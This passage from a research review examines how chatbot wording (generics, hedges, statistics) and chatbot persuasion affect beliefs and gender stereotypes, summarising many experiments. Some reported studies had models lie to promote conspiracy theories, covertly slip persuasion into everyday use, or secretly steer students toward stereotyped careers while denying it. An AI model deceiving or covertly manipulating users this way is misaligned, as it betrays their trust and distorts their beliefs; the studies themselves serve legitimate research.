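Generics encourage people to treat a group as a kind and to expect its next member to be like the others, but sentences with "most" can do that too. The cause people infer depends more on the trait and the surrounding text, so the evidence doesn't support the strong claim that the grammatical form of a generic produces belief in an essence. When a text gives no cause, people tend to look for one inside the members of the group, and this seems the most relevant finding for chatbots. A one-line answer about girls and dolls leaves the cause open, but another sentence about toy shops might supply one.

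That conclusion relies on a review by critics of the older view, including Neufeld, Guillermo Del Pinal and Rachel Sterken. Neufeld and Del Pinal also helped run the experiments on "most", and Sterken worked on Hoicka's study. The critics accept that generics can lead to essentialism and dispute only how directly and distinctively generics do so. Both sides rely on studies of groups that participants first encountered in the laboratory, whereas a user who asks about women already has some explanation of how women differ from men, and one sentence from a chatbot may do little to replace it.

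### What hedges change

If generics lead readers to conclude too much, chatbots could qualify them, but this helps only if readers take in the qualification and remember it. Some psychologists doubt that they do. In a 2011 study by Leslie and colleagues, adults accepted about half of a set of false sentences such as "all ducks lay eggs", although only female ducks do. The researchers argued that when people read a sentence with a more exact word, such as "all", they fall back on the generic, "ducks lay eggs". If so, people might remember "some nurses are careless" as "nurses are careless".

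However, most of the evidence that people treat quantified statements as generics (such as "ducks lay eggs") concerns "all", which people often use loosely to mean "very many". When the researchers checked beforehand whether participants knew that male ducks do not lay eggs, the share of sentences like "all ducks lay eggs" that they accepted fell from 51 to 19 per cent. Later experiments in several languages found that people's mistakes depended on the context and the exact wording ("all", "all the" or "each"), which a general tendency to treat statements as generics would not explain. Users may still forget hedges, but these studies give little reason to assume that they forget most of them.

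Peters and colleagues tested how hedges affect readers' immediate judgements of a claim. They took 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medicine papers, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", and wrote three versions of each, one as a generic, one in the past tense and one with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). They recruited 192 people without a postgraduate degree and 240 with one, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers, and collected 100 sets of answers from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The participants and chatbots rated each conclusion on five-point scales for how widely it applied and how credible it was.

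Averaged over people and chatbots, hedges lowered ratings of how widely a conclusion applied by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and the past tense lowered them by 0.36. Hedged conclusions seemed slightly less credible than generics, by 0.14 points, while those in the past tense seemed very slightly more credible. Past-tense wording such as "Statins reduced the risk" may therefore discourage overgeneralising without making the finding sound doubtful. The differences are modest, and they may partly reflect what people thought a sentence claimed rather than what they believed about statins.

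Laypeople rated the generics as applying more widely than psychologists did, by 0.32 points, and more widely than biomedical researchers did, by 0.48. They were also less sensitive to wording: changing a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' ratings by about half a point more than it lowered laypeople's, and an earlier study with laypeople alone had found no difference between the two forms. Careful wording therefore seems to be least helpful to the readers who know least about the subject. Both chatbots rated the generics as applying even more widely than laypeople did, and ChatGPT-5 rated them more than a full point higher for credibility. These ratings may help to explain why summaries by language models so often turn qualified findings into generics, though they do not mean that chatbots believe the claims.

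Different hedges also gave readers different impressions. Almost two-thirds of participants in Peters and colleagues' study preferred "the study suggests" for reporting a result, and many disliked "might". One complained that it "is guarded to a point where it avoids stating anything at all". Some phrases that look cautious do not weaken a claim. When the psychologist Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues put "this study shows" or "demonstrates" in front of a generic sentence, students often judged it at least as conclusive as the generic alone. A chatbot that writes "research shows that women are more cautious" has probably strengthened the generalisation.

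The most detailed evidence on hedges in chatbot-style answers to ordinary questions comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues. It compared hedged, plain and emphatic responses, and also varied how much information they contained. Brief responses gave one fact and one source, while detailed ones gave at least two facts, two sources and two statistics. All participants saw every combination, half the time for factual claims and half the time for opinions taken from an online debating forum.

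Wu and colleagues separated a change of side from a change in strength. They recentred each rating so that it ran from −50 (certainly false, or complete disagreement) to +50, and defined the shift as

shift = a × (rating after − rating before)

where a is +1 if the AI supported the claim and −1 if it opposed it. Someone who moves from −20 to −5 after a supportive response has a shift of 15 but has not changed sides. Someone who moves from −5 to +10 has the same shift and has changed sides. A study that counted only changes of side would record no effect on the first person.

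More detailed responses moved people's ratings about 4 points further towards the AI's position and more than doubled the odds that they changed sides. Plain responses also roughly doubled those odds compared with hedged ones. Emphatic responses moved ratings further than hedged ones, but did not reliably raise the odds of changing sides. Phrases like "undoubtedly" may make people who already lean towards the AI's view surer of it while putting off those who don't.

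People also moved away from the AI's position more often when it hedged, in about 23 per cent of cases compared with about 18 per cent for the other styles. Misunderstanding explains many of these shifts, since participants misread which side the AI was on about one time in ten. But they misread hedged responses about as often as emphatic ones, so something else about hedging must also have moved some people away from the AI's position.

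Because hedges make an answer less persuasive, hedging a well-established claim makes people less likely to learn something true. In the factual half of the experiment, the AI was always right, and its responses raised the share of correct judgements from 63 to 80 per cent. Yet some of its hedges were plainly out of place, as when it wrote that it believed the 2016 Summer Olympics "might" have been in Rio de Janeiro.

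Earlier experiments summarised by Wu and colleagues suggest that chatbots should match their hedging to the strength of the evidence. In one, users who read "I'm not sure" were more likely to check the answer themselves. In another, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. In a third, users trusted an AI more, and did better at their task, when it expressed a suitable amount of uncertainty than when it expressed very little or sounded overconfident.

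Hedges such as "might" and "I'm not sure" concern the evidence, whereas individuation hedges concern differences within the group. A chatbot can be certain that nurses differ from one another, and a reader can accept this without doubting the rest of the answer. Results for the first kind of hedge are therefore a poor guide to the effects of individuation hedges.

### One question, four answers

Suppose a father whose daughter is choosing her school subjects asks a chatbot, "Do women want to become engineers?" Here are four possible answers, with invented facts and figures.

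| Type of answer | Wording |
|---|---|
| Generic | Women prefer other fields to engineering. |
| Individuation hedge | Women's interests vary a great deal, so it is hard to generalise. |
| Percentage | About 8 per cent of women leaving school plan to study engineering, compared with 20 per cent of men. |
| Structural explanation | Fewer women than men choose engineering, mainly because many girls' schools do not teach the physics course it requires. |

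None of the experiments described above compared answers like these with one another, so any claim about what a reader would infer from each is a prediction. Some of these predictions have much better evidence than others.

After reading the generic, the father would probably conclude that nearly all women prefer other fields. He would be right by the invented figures, since 92 per cent do, but the sentence doesn't indicate that 80 per cent of men do too. Gelman (2021) points out in *Generics in society* that generics gain their power from what they leave unstated. This one leaves out the comparison with men, and the father is likely to assume a bigger difference than the real one. He is also likely to attribute the difference to something about women, as people tend to do when a text offers no other cause, though not necessarily to an inborn essence. Noyes and Keil's results suggest that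 a sentence about preferences would encourage belief in such an essence less than a sentence about bodies would.

The individuation hedge contradicts the belief that generics most reliably encourage, that members of a group are much alike. It should therefore make the father less willing to guess his daughter's interests from her sex. This is the least certain of the four predictions because it is inferred from the effects of generics, not from a test of the hedge. The answer also doesn't give him a figure or a cause. If he already thinks that women dislike machines, he can agree that women vary and still think so. Zhu's worry about hidden discrimination also applies if girls are missing out on physics lessons.

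The percentages leave him much less to fill in. He can see that engineering is a minority choice for both sexes and that the difference is 12 percentage points. The experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that he would find an answer with statistics and sources more convincing than one without. But the figures don't explain the difference any more than the generic does, and he may well assume the same cause. The figures may also influence him less than they should when he judges a particular woman. In 2017 Matthew Hammond and Cimpian found that people's generic beliefs about groups predicted their social judgements better than their statistical beliefs did. The father could remember "8 per cent" correctly and still judge an individual woman by a vaguer belief that women are not engineers.

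If he accepted the structural explanation, he would still expect fewer women than men in engineering, but for a different reason. To test whether he had accepted it, someone could ask him whether a girl who moves to a school that teaches the physics course becomes more likely to choose engineering. He should expect so if he has accepted the structural explanation, but should expect little difference if he thinks the gap comes from women's nature. Like the question about the adopted Zarpie, this one tests what people expect to stay the same when a child moves to new surroundings. Vasilyeva's experiments support this prediction fairly well for groups that people know nothing about. The prediction is weaker for women and engineering, because the father may already have firm views and may not believe what the chatbot tells him about schools.

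Eleanor Chestnut and Ellen Markman found in a 2018 study that "girls are as good as boys at math" implies to readers that boys are probably better. The sentence makes boys the standard that girls have to reach. If the chatbot tried to encourage the daughter with a fifth answer, that women are as good at engineering as men, the father could come away with a slightly stronger stereotype than he had before.

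## How persuasive are AI statements in general, and why?

People can understand a chatbot's explanation of why few women become engineers without believing it. Knowing how far chatbots move other beliefs helps us judge whether a change in stereotypes is large or small. Most of the evidence concerns beliefs about conspiracy theories and government policies. When researchers tell a chatbot to persuade, a single conversation often moves these beliefs by between a third and half of a standard deviation, and sometimes by more.

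### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Many psychologists thought that facts would do little to change conspiracy believers' minds, because the theories meet a psychological need, such as a need for certainty. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation for why believers are hard to persuade. Believers often know a great deal about their theory, so a general rebuttal may not address the evidence that convinced them. A language model can respond to that evidence directly.

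Costello and colleagues asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain why they believed it, and then rate it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers gave the reasons and the rating to GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and told it to argue the person out of the theory. People in a comparison group chatted with the model about a neutral topic. Each conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

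In the first of two experiments, people whose theory the model disputed lowered their belief in it by 16.8 points more than the comparison group did. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who rated their theory as extremely important to them. The researchers questioned the first experiment's participants again after ten days and two months, and found no sign that the effect had faded.

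The two results are equivalent to standardised effects of 1.15 and 0.79, which are very large for psychology, partly because of who took part. Dividing the 16.8-point fall by 1.15 implies a standard deviation of about 15 points. That is narrow for a 100-point scale, probably because the experiments included only people who started in the upper half. The same fall would produce a smaller standardised effect in a sample with a full range of opinions. In a further sample of less attentive survey-takers, Costello and colleagues found a fall of 11 points and an effect of 0.53.

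Later trials suggest that the first results were somewhat high. Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg run the AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review of randomised trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the Observatory's November 2026 release as finding an average reduction in conspiracy beliefs of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That is probably the best single benchmark for a chatbot correcting a false belief, but it doesn't measure effects on other kinds of belief.

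Velez and colleagues found that one openly persuasive chatbot conversation about a universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. An effect of about a third of a standard deviation can therefore change whether a fifth of people support a policy.

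Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Talking to AI can reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the claims by Costello and colleagues' model as accurate, and that the dialogues did not reduce belief in conspiracies that really happened. The model may have persuaded people because it was right.

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) casts doubt on that conclusion. Researchers had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with models that were told to argue for or against it and were allowed to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants found a model more informative when it promoted the theory. Later corrections reversed the increase in belief, and models told to give only accurate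 information raised belief much less. If the same holds for beliefs about groups, conversations with chatbots could teach false stereotypes as well as correct them.

### Conversations and written messages

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on political opinions, from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The researchers told each model which side to argue. They measured its effect as the difference in average final opinion between the people it tried to persuade and a comparison group that had no persuasive conversation. The statements covered 707 issues, so the results do not depend on any one policy.

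Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message by the same model instead of talking with it. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points (41 per cent) further than reading its message did. For the larger GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points (52 per cent). These figures work out to a shift of about 7 points for a message and a little over 10 for a conversation.

Reading a message had about two-thirds of the effect of having a conversation. This matters for questions about groups, since someone who asks why few men become nurses may read one answer and leave. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and contained more text than the messages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of their advantage came from the exchange itself rather than the extra material.

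A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained, which would be about 4 points. The tuition study by Chen and colleagues found a similar loss over five weeks. Changes in conspiracy beliefs faded much less. This may be because a believer who learns that a key piece of evidence is false has little reason to forget it, whereas people keep hearing arguments for the other side of a policy debate. No experiment has tested this explanation by comparing the two kinds of belief.

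### Size, training and personal data

Larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation that went into a model's initial training, and fitted a line across all the models:

persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

Ten times as much computation adds 1.6 points to the effect on the 100-point scale, and a hundred times as much adds about 3.2. However, the researchers found no reliable relation between size and effect among the models that companies had prepared for release. The companies had not disclosed how much computation they used, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. Each company had also trained its models further in its own way.

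Post-training is the further training that turns a model that only continues text into a product that answers questions. It can affect persuasiveness more than model size does. OpenAI released one version of GPT-4o in August 2024 and another in March 2025, and the two are thought to be the same size. The later version moved opinions 3.5 points more than the earlier one, a larger gain than the trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation.

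Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two ways of training models to be more persuasive. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from an earlier experiment made no significant difference. The second method used a separate model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move someone's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the separate model selected the one it predicted would move opinion furthest. This added 2.3 points on average to the effect of two openly available Llama models. The effect of the smaller one, which can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

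Hackenburg and colleagues found that using personal information, such as age, gender and party, made chatbots only slightly more persuasive, although many people worry about this kind of targeting. Together, the three methods they tried added only 0.43 points, and none added more than one. But the models without personal information could still read and respond to what participants wrote, as any chatbot can. The experiments therefore show that a profile adds little to a conversation about policy, but they don't show whether the same is true of responding to a person's own reasons, the approach that the conspiracy dialogues relied on.

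### Information and its cost in accuracy

The use of facts and evidence may help explain why the conversations are persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight different instructions, including to use facts and evidence, to tell stories, to appeal to the listener's moral values, and simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simplest instruction. Appeals to the listener's values did worse than the simplest instruction.

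The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of instructions, because Hackenburg and colleagues did not assign the number of claims at random. The correlation between claims and persuasion across the eight instructions was 0.76, but its interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

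Chatbots that made more claims often made more false ones. A fact-checking model rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, make 22 checkable claims per conversation, and get 30 per cent of them wrong.

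The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

Newer models may have less trouble being both informative and accurate. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), the chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, and 95.7 per cent of its claims passed the accuracy threshold. This shows that a chatbot can be both, but the study used only one model, so the result may not apply to most chatbots.

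### Do all models persuade in the same way?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. The models argued about the federal minimum wage and, as in the earlier tuition study, about lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants. In the second experiment, in November 2025, each model argued against the participant's own view. The table shows how many percentage points it added to the share of people on its side overall, when told simply to persuade, and when told to use information.

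| Model | Overall | Told simply to persuade | Told to use information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive and Grok the least on both issues, though the differences between models next to each other in the ranking were small. All four companies have since released newer models, so the ranking is a poor guide to their current ones. The instruction to use information had worked best in the British experiments, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect.

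The researchers also had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers was barely related to how much people changed their views. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, was associated with much larger changes, and rebutting the user with smaller ones. However, these differences may arise because a model is more likely to suggest a call to someone it is already persuading and to argue with someone it isn't. Hedging was also associated with less persuasion, consistent with the randomised comparison by Wu and colleagues.

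Chatbots often persuade by supplying relevant information, but probably in other ways too. *Just the facts*, a follow-up to the conspiracy experiments, tested eight versions of the dialogue with 1,297 participants and found that the effect persisted in most versions.

It is also unclear how much of the effect is specific to AI. *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, which pooled eight studies with 20,184 participants, found no significant overall difference between language models and human persuaders. More recent comparisons favour the models. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, a chatbot raised support for the lower tuition fees by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also found that models were more persuasive than expert humans in four experiments that did not tell participants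 whether their partner was a person or a machine.

### What makes people resist

In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted generative AI more changed their beliefs more, which suggests that lowering trust would weaken persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. They all discussed the misconception with ChatGPT, which argued for the view most academic economists hold. Before the discussion, some participants read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards sources favouring the other party. A stronger version of the message added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

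Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who had read nothing about bias, and by 0.86 among those who had read the stronger message. The message therefore reduced the effect by 28 per cent (confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent). Of those who read it, 22 per cent gave up the misconception entirely, compared with 34 per cent of those who had read nothing about bias. Participants who read the stronger message stayed interested in the conversation, and they wrote and argued more.

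A warning that mentions no party can work too. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had some of their 3,208 participants read a few sentences before a political conversation, explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and may present only one side if someone instructs them to persuade. This warning cut persuasion by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60). Telling people which side the model would take did not reduce persuasion significantly further. The warning did not significantly lower participants' general trust in AI, but the messages about party bias lowered it slightly.

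People read the warning moments before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether a lesson at school or a notice on a website would still help weeks later. They also don't show that the warning makes people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants resisted a chatbot that argued for the expert view, so more of them kept their misconceptions. A user who has learned to distrust chatbots might also reject an accurate correction of a stereotype about immigrants.

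Warnings may also protect people less from stereotypes than from political arguments. According to the theory behind Orchinik and Rand's experiment, people resist when they recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. A father who asks a chatbot about school subjects and reads that women prefer other fields has no reason to see this as persuasion. It is unclear whether a general warning would make him more careful.

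### How much of this applies to stereotypes and self-image?

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers told the chatbot to persuade. Ordinary chatbots have no such instruction, which can make a large difference. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), voters discussed a policy issue with a model. When the researchers steered the models, voters moved an average of 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. When the same models conversed naturally, the researchers detected no effect, and the confidence interval excluded the smallest effect they had decided in advance would matter.

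A chatbot can change beliefs without arguing at length, as the short responses in the experiment by Wu and colleagues did. Those responses took a clear position on the claim, though, which a chatbot discussing a policy in its usual way may avoid doing. The effect of an answer on beliefs about groups may therefore depend largely on whether it takes a position. For example, "women prefer other fields" is a definite claim about what women prefer, while "women's interests vary a great deal" is a claim only about how much their interests vary.

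The models in the political experiments also often argued against what participants already believed, which left more room for their views to change. In the British experiments, the average effect was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, compared with 9.4 among all participants. A stereotype in a chatbot's answer will often match what the user already thinks, in which case it can only make the user somewhat surer. Participants were also paid to hold the conversation. When Velez and colleagues had a chatbot slip its arguments into people's everyday use for eight weeks, the effect was about a tenth of that of one open conversation. The effects of 0.36 and 0.45 standard deviations therefore better indicate what a chatbot can achieve through deliberate persuasion than what a passing remark about a group is likely to do.

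The beliefs also differ. Some stereotypes resemble the factual claims in the conspiracy studies because evidence can bear on them, such as how many nurses are caring or how many immigrants commit crimes. Researchers have since used similar dialogues against antisemitic conspiracy theories, which are beliefs about a group. Studies of policy attitudes are a worse guide to such beliefs, and neither they nor the conspiracy studies measured warmth towards a group.

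Beliefs about oneself are even further from what the political experiments tested. In an argument about rent control, a model can supply facts the user has never heard, and if Hackenburg and colleagues are right, much of its influence comes from those facts. But when a woman describes a quarrel with her sister, the model has only her account to work with, and she can check its praise of her patience against a lifetime of memories. She may also want the praise to be true, whereas none of the political experiments offered participants a flattering conclusion about their own character.

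## Can a chatbot make users hold a stereotype more strongly?

Few researchers have had an AI system express a stereotype and then looked for changes in its users. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and her colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they asked users whether they believed the stereotype a chatbot had endorsed. Other teams mostly recorded what people wrote or chose with AI help. Changes in writing or choices can be unfair whatever people believe, but they are weaker evidence that people hold a stereotype more strongly.

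### A chatbot that endorses a claim about mathematics

Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2024), in *Stereo-typing*, had 990 people use a chatbot that endorsed the claim that men outperform women in mathematics, which the researchers regard as false. Some participants saw the reply appear gradually, as if someone were typing it, an animation that many commercial chatbots use. Women who saw this animation believed the stereotype more than women who didn't, and were more willing to share it.

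The chatbot endorsed the stereotype in both versions, so the comparison measures only the effect of the animation. Measuring how much the claim itself changed people's minds would require a comparison group whose chatbot talked about something else.

In a 2025 conference poster with almost the same title, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues gave a p-value below 0.001 for the effect on women. If the animation made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand experiments. The p-value also allows a rough estimate of the effect's minimum size. If about half of the participants were women, split evenly between the two versions, a simple comparison of averages would reach that p-value only with a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. That would be nearly as large as the 0.36 that Velez and colleagues found for a whole persuasive conversation about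 basic income. This seems large for a cosmetic feature, and surprising effects often shrink when researchers repeat the experiment.

The result changed as the team collected more data. Williams-Ceci, Minkowitz and colleagues (2025) preregistered two experiments with 2,065 Americans, recording their plans before collecting the data, and reported the results in *Anthropomorphic AI chatbots reinforce the credibility of a sexist stereotype*. Politically conservative women rated the stereotype as more accurate when the chatbot had lifelike features, but liberal women and conservative men did not. The team's latest paper, *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women's Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, covers four experiments with 2,774 people and reports the same pattern for mathematics.

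The final experiment used a different gender stereotype, one that liberals are more inclined to believe. This time the chatbot's humanlike features influenced liberal women, but only indirectly, by changing how they saw the chatbot.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues suggest that the effect requires a stereotype that fits the woman's political outlook and also concerns her own group. A stereotype about her own group may cause social identity threat, the worry that other people will judge her by a negative belief about women. For the mathematics claim, conservative men meet only the first condition and liberal women only the second. The researchers call this explanation speculation. They also added the political condition only after the results had split by politics, so those results can't be used to test it, and the final experiment is a better test.

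### Perceived mind and trust

The team used mediation analysis to ask why lifelike features mattered. Its proposed chain is that the features make the chatbot seem more like something with a mind, that people trust it more as a result, and that they then believe more of what it tells them. In the simplest case, with one link between the feature and the belief, the calculation is

indirect effect = a × b

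Here a is how much the feature raises perceived mind, and b is how much higher belief is for each extra point of perceived mind among people who saw the same version. Suppose the animation raises perceived mind by 0.5 points, and belief is 0.4 points higher for each extra point. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points. If the total difference in belief between the two versions is 0.25 points, perceived mind would account for most of it.

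The evidence is weakest for link b. The researchers randomly assigned who saw a lifelike chatbot, but they could not randomly assign who would sense a mind in it. A woman who already thinks men are better at mathematics may find a chatbot sensible and trustworthy because it agrees with her. Her belief would then have produced her trust, and the analysis would give much the same numbers. The team reports ruling out one rival, cognitive explanation, but that doesn't settle the direction of cause and effect.

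The same problem affects the result for liberal women. An indirect effect can be statistically significant even when average belief hardly differs between the two versions, because it covers only one of the ways the feature could affect belief. A difference between the versions in liberal women's average belief in the second stereotype would have been more convincing.

### Can readers rely on the political split?

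The first report was about women in general, and the later ones were only about conservative women. These reports are compatible because the average for all women would still rise if conservative women responded strongly and liberal women hardly at all.

But a sample can be divided in many ways. Gender and politics alone give four groups, and if the animation had no effect on anybody, there would still be about a 19 per cent chance that at least one group would show a significant result at the usual 5 per cent level. Preregistration guards against this if the plan names the group. An earlier abstract of the four-experiment paper describes all four experiments as preregistered, but the latest one omits the word. That may be just an edit, but with a finding like this it is worth checking which predictions the team wrote down before each experiment.

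The lack of a significant effect among liberal women also does not show that they respond differently from conservative women. Suppose the effect is 0.30 standard deviations in one group and 0.12 in the other, each with a margin of error of 0.20. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.18 with a margin of error of 0.28, so the two groups might respond identically. Researchers would have to test that difference to show that the effect depends on politics.

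The experiments make it fairly likely that presenting a chatbot as humanlike can lead some women to find a stereotype about women more credible. It is much less certain which women are affected, and all the evidence comes from one team. The evidence would be much stronger if a separate team predicted the political pattern in advance and then found it.

A chatbot's manner probably does little to strengthen gender stereotypes if the chatbot makes no claims about women. *Designed to Please* (Feuer, 2026), an undergraduate thesis, tested whether an eager-to-please female voice would strengthen these stereotypes. 202 people planned a trip with a voice assistant that sounded male or female and was either highly sycophantic or not. The experiment found no effect on stereotypes, but with about 100 people on each side of a comparison, it could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 standard deviations,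 and one travel-planning session is very little exposure.

### Stereotypes in essays

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. Each student read the same short biography, with either a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. Forty students wrote without AI. The others had to send at least three messages to an assistant based on Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers told the neutral version of the assistant to suggest careers based only on the graduate's experience and skills. They told the biased version to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, and not to admit doing so.

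Hossain and colleagues counted a job as stereotypical for the graduate if people of the same gender hold more than 60 per cent of such jobs in the United States. By that measure, 71 per cent of the essays written with the biased assistant recommended a stereotypical job, compared with 45 per cent of those written without AI and 39 per cent of those written with the neutral assistant. Hossain and colleagues describe students with the biased assistant as nearly four times more likely to recommend such a job than those with the neutral one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The percentage of essays recommending a stereotypical job was 1.8 times as high with the biased assistant as with the neutral one.

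Most of the change was in the essays about women. With the biased assistant, 70 per cent of them recommended a typically female job, compared with 15 per cent with the neutral assistant. Of the essays about men, 74 per cent recommended a typically male job with the biased assistant, compared with 62 per cent with the neutral one.

There is only weak evidence that the neutral assistant made students less prone to stereotypes than they were on their own. The difference between 39 per cent with the assistant and 45 per cent without it could easily be due to chance in groups of about 40. Students using the neutral assistant also gave typically male jobs to about 60 per cent of the women and about 60 per cent of the men, so the assistant seems to have favoured male-dominated careers for everyone.

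The researchers also measured how the essays described the graduates. A classifier, itself a small language model, sorted each sentence as agentic, meaning that it describes ambition, independence or achievement, or communal, meaning that it describes warmth and cooperation. An essay's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic, and the agency gap is

agency gap = average score for men − average score for women

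| Who wrote the essays | Men | Women | Agency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Students with the neutral assistant | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Students with the biased assistant | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| The biased model on its own | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

Students described women as less agentic than men even without AI. The biased assistant doubled this gap, again by changing what they wrote about women. The gap was still smaller than when the model wrote alone, and students' scores for women varied widely, so some students probably adopted much more of the model's language than others.

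Hossain and colleagues conclude that students can "unknowingly internalize gender stereotypes", but they never asked the students what they believed about women and work. When asked whether anything about the assistant had seemed unusual, none of the 42 students with the biased version reported any unusual suggestions. However, students can miss a slant without absorbing it. A student with an essay to finish may accept "nurse" because it is a reasonable answer and the assistant has already supplied the reasons. Consistent with this, the biased model on its own recommended stereotypical jobs in 74 per cent of its essays, hardly more than the students who used it did. The researchers could have had the students write a second career plan, for another graduate and without the assistant, and checked whether the gap was still there.

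An earlier experiment found no transfer at all. Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, studied 231 people who wrote reviews of a business plan in German. Some wrote without help, and others could accept sentences suggested by GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. One of the researchers' measures gives each word w a score,

bias(w) = log [P(w | male) / P(w | female)]

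where the two probabilities are how often the word turns up near male and near female terms. A word that is equally common near both scores zero. The reviews written with AI suggestions showed no more gender bias than the others, on this measure or on two further tests.

The suggestions had no measurable bias either, so the writers had no bias to pick up from them. GPT-2's embeddings, the numbers it uses to represent words, did have a gender bias, but this bias did not appear in the sentences it suggested. Writers also have few occasions to describe men or women when reviewing a business plan. The null result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when an assistant does produce stereotypes.

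### Does the writing change the writer?

A chatbot might strengthen a user's stereotypes through what psychologists call the saying-is-believing effect, in which people who argue for a position they did not hold come to agree with it more. Someone who writes with an assistant's suggestions is, to some extent, arguing for a position that came from the assistant.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), which Williams-Ceci wrote with a different group of colleagues, is the best evidence that this happens. People wrote with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side of an issue, and their own attitudes shifted towards that side, mostly without their noticing. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* explains that the team wanted to study something subtler than an AI-written essay or a debate with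 a chatbot. Unlike in the essay experiment, the researchers measured attitudes as well as text. But the attitudes were about societal issues, and these may change more easily than a view of women formed over a lifetime.

*Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) came closer to testing stereotypes. In the study, 672 people evaluated two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John, with suggestions from a writing assistant. The suggestions for John were always neutral. For Jennifer, they were neutral, typically female ("supportive", "empathetic") or typically male ("analytical", "ambitious"). People who wrote with the typically male words judged Jennifer more competent and offered her a higher salary, but were less willing to work with her. So a few suggested words can affect how the writer judges the person described. But someone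 can decide that Jennifer is analytical without changing any belief about women in general.

### Following a biased recommendation

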